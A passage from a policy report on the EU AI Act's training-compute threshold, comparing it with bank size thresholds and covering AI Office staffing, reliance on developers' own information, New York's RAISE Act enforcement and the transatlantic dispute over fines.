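In 2018 Congress raised the threshold from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, although the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion at the end of 2022, failed in March 2023. It is disputed whether the older rules would have prevented the failure, but a bank below the new threshold could still cause serious trouble.

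Banks just below a regulatory threshold seem to limit their growth. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that these banks expanded their assets and loans more slowly. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), published by the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, also found some evidence of banks avoiding the $10 billion line. It mentions anecdotes about banks that waited to cross it through a large merger, which spreads the new costs over a much larger business.

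A 1995 banking reform provides a cleaner test because researchers could compare the years before and after it. The Community Reinvestment Act requires banks to help meet the credit needs of the areas they serve, and the reform introduced heavier requirements for banks with more than $250 million in assets. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022) reports that an unusual number of banks were just below $250 million from 1996 to 2004. No such cluster existed between 1986 and 1993, so the threshold is a likely cause.

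Economists can use these clusters to estimate what regulation costs. For example, a bank with $9.9 billion in assets could have the chance to grow to $10.5 billion and earn 1% a year on the extra $600 million. If it chooses not to grow, it presumably expects the additional rules to cost more than the $6 million a year it gives up. Alvero and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this reasoning to the Dodd–Frank Act and found that its costs were substantial but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. Like banks, AI developers that want lighter rules have a reason to quote high figures.

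The Kansas City Fed notes that stricter oversight may have slowed bank growth by discouraging mergers, but that monetary and fiscal policy also affect the size of banks. Inflation moves banks closer to a threshold fixed in dollars, much as cheaper computing moves developers closer to one fixed in FLOP.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways:

- **Growth is much faster in AI.** A bank that grows by 5% a year takes about two years to go from $9 billion to $10 billion, which gives it time to slow down. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. A leading developer may go from well below a threshold to far above it with a single model, and it would lose its place among the leaders if it held back.
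- **A developer can give up compute without giving up much capability.** A bank that wants to stay small has to forgo loans and the income from them. A developer can distil a larger model or use better data.
- **Banks can't divide their business so easily.** A bank's assets all count towards one total, but a developer could release ten models at 9 × 10^24 FLOP each without crossing the European threshold.
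- **Size is a better measure of the harm a bank can do.** More depositors and borrowers suffer if a larger bank fails, whereas an efficient small model can be more dangerous than an old large one.

Regulators can also check a bank's assets in its accounts, while the European Commission normally relies on a provider's own estimate of its training compute. So the banking studies can't be used to predict how many AI developers will stay below a threshold, though they support the general claim that companies respond to thresholds. They are most relevant to a company slightly below the European threshold that isn't trying to compete with the leading developers.

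### Supervising a few companies closely

A threshold that covers few companies lets a small regulator examine each one in depth. In July 2026, a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, put the number working on enforcement at about 35 and argued that they should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models.

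The European Commission has also proposed 38 additional posts, the same number as in the existing safety team. Financial Express, citing AP, reported that the EU had already added these staff, but Soares reports that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, so they had probably not been filled.

The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had asked for much more in July 2025, when they called for 100 staff in the safety unit and 200 in the whole team implementing the Act. The table shows the number of safety staff per company for different numbers of each. The middle row is based on the most favourable case, in which every proposed post goes to the safety team.

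| Safety staff | Per company if 5 are covered | If 15 are covered | If 40 are covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 (July 2026) | 7.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 76 (with all the proposed posts) | 15.2 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| 100 (the chairs' recommendation) | 20.0 | 6.7 | 2.5 |

With one person per company, the Office could read a provider's model report but could hardly check it. Slaughter and May warn that a growing number of models above the threshold could overwhelm the Commission and make enforcement difficult. But the Office could divide its staff unevenly, assigning ten people to a leading laboratory and spending a few days a year on a company with an old, mediocre model.

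Even with more staff, the regulator would still depend on the companies it supervises. To check a provider's claim that its model can't help anyone make a virus, the Office needs virologists, people who know how to draw out hidden abilities, enough computing power to run the tests, and access to the model. The provider already has most of these. Few companies train the largest models, so most people with direct experience of the work are employed by those companies or used to be.

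The chairs therefore wanted the European Commission to change how it recruits. They pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which approaches candidates directly, hires quickly and pays technical staff significantly more than is usual in government. It has hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such hires bring the necessary knowledge, but a regulator that recruits from the companies it supervises must also manage conflicts of interest, especially if its staff might want to return to those companies.

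The 2026 incidents illustrate the Commission's dependence on information from companies. According to Financial Express, Commission officials said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before making them public. Virkkunen later said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, which may also be accurate, since there were several incidents. The Commission did not find the problem itself in either account.

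Employees are another source of information, which matters most at companies that few outsiders can observe. The chairs had recommended a dedicated channel for reports about AI, which could be anonymous. The Commission has since introduced a tool that lets technology workers report possible violations confidentially. The Commission can also interview employees during an investigation.

New York is still building its capacity to supervise developers. DIGIT, its new office for the RAISE Act, announced its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Staff from the state's financial regulator were already working on the law, and large developers will have to pay assessments, which are charges on regulated companies. The attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, the National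 Law Review reports.

The state has also set up a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. The Paypers reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital. It could reduce the regulator's reliance on companies' own tests if developers give it enough access to their models.

### The transatlantic dispute

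Most of the companies above the European threshold are American, so strict enforcement of the AI Act can look like action against the United States. The clearest warning so far came under another law, the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition on the largest digital platforms. Soares reports that when the European Commission announced it would fine Google €890 million for breaching that law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price".

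For a company with a worldwide turnover of €300 billion, the maximum fine under the AI Act would be 3% of turnover, or €9 billion, about ten times the fine against Google. The Commission has reason to expect Trump to respond in the same way to a fine for poor safety testing, although his remarks do not show that he would.

The Act's defenders can point out that the threshold applies to every company regardless of nationality. It probably covers Mistral, and the AI Office reportedly sent requests for information to Chinese companies too. California, New York and Illinois have also placed special duties on the largest developers, so concern about these companies is not limited to Europe. But the French and German governments sought a higher threshold to help their own companies, which makes it easier to argue that European policy is partly meant to protect local industry.

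Raising the threshold could strengthen that accusation. By Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimates, raising it to 10^26 FLOP would have removed Mistral from the strictest tier and left only American companies in it. European developers are still likely to be among the first to benefit.

The dispute also affects how the Commission uses its powers. Before enforcement began in August 2026, researchers and civil society organisations sent Commission leaders a letter urging them to use these powers "with confidence and resolve" and arguing that the system would lose credibility without penalties in appropriate cases. SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a risk without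 fining it, which would be harder to describe as taking money from American companies.
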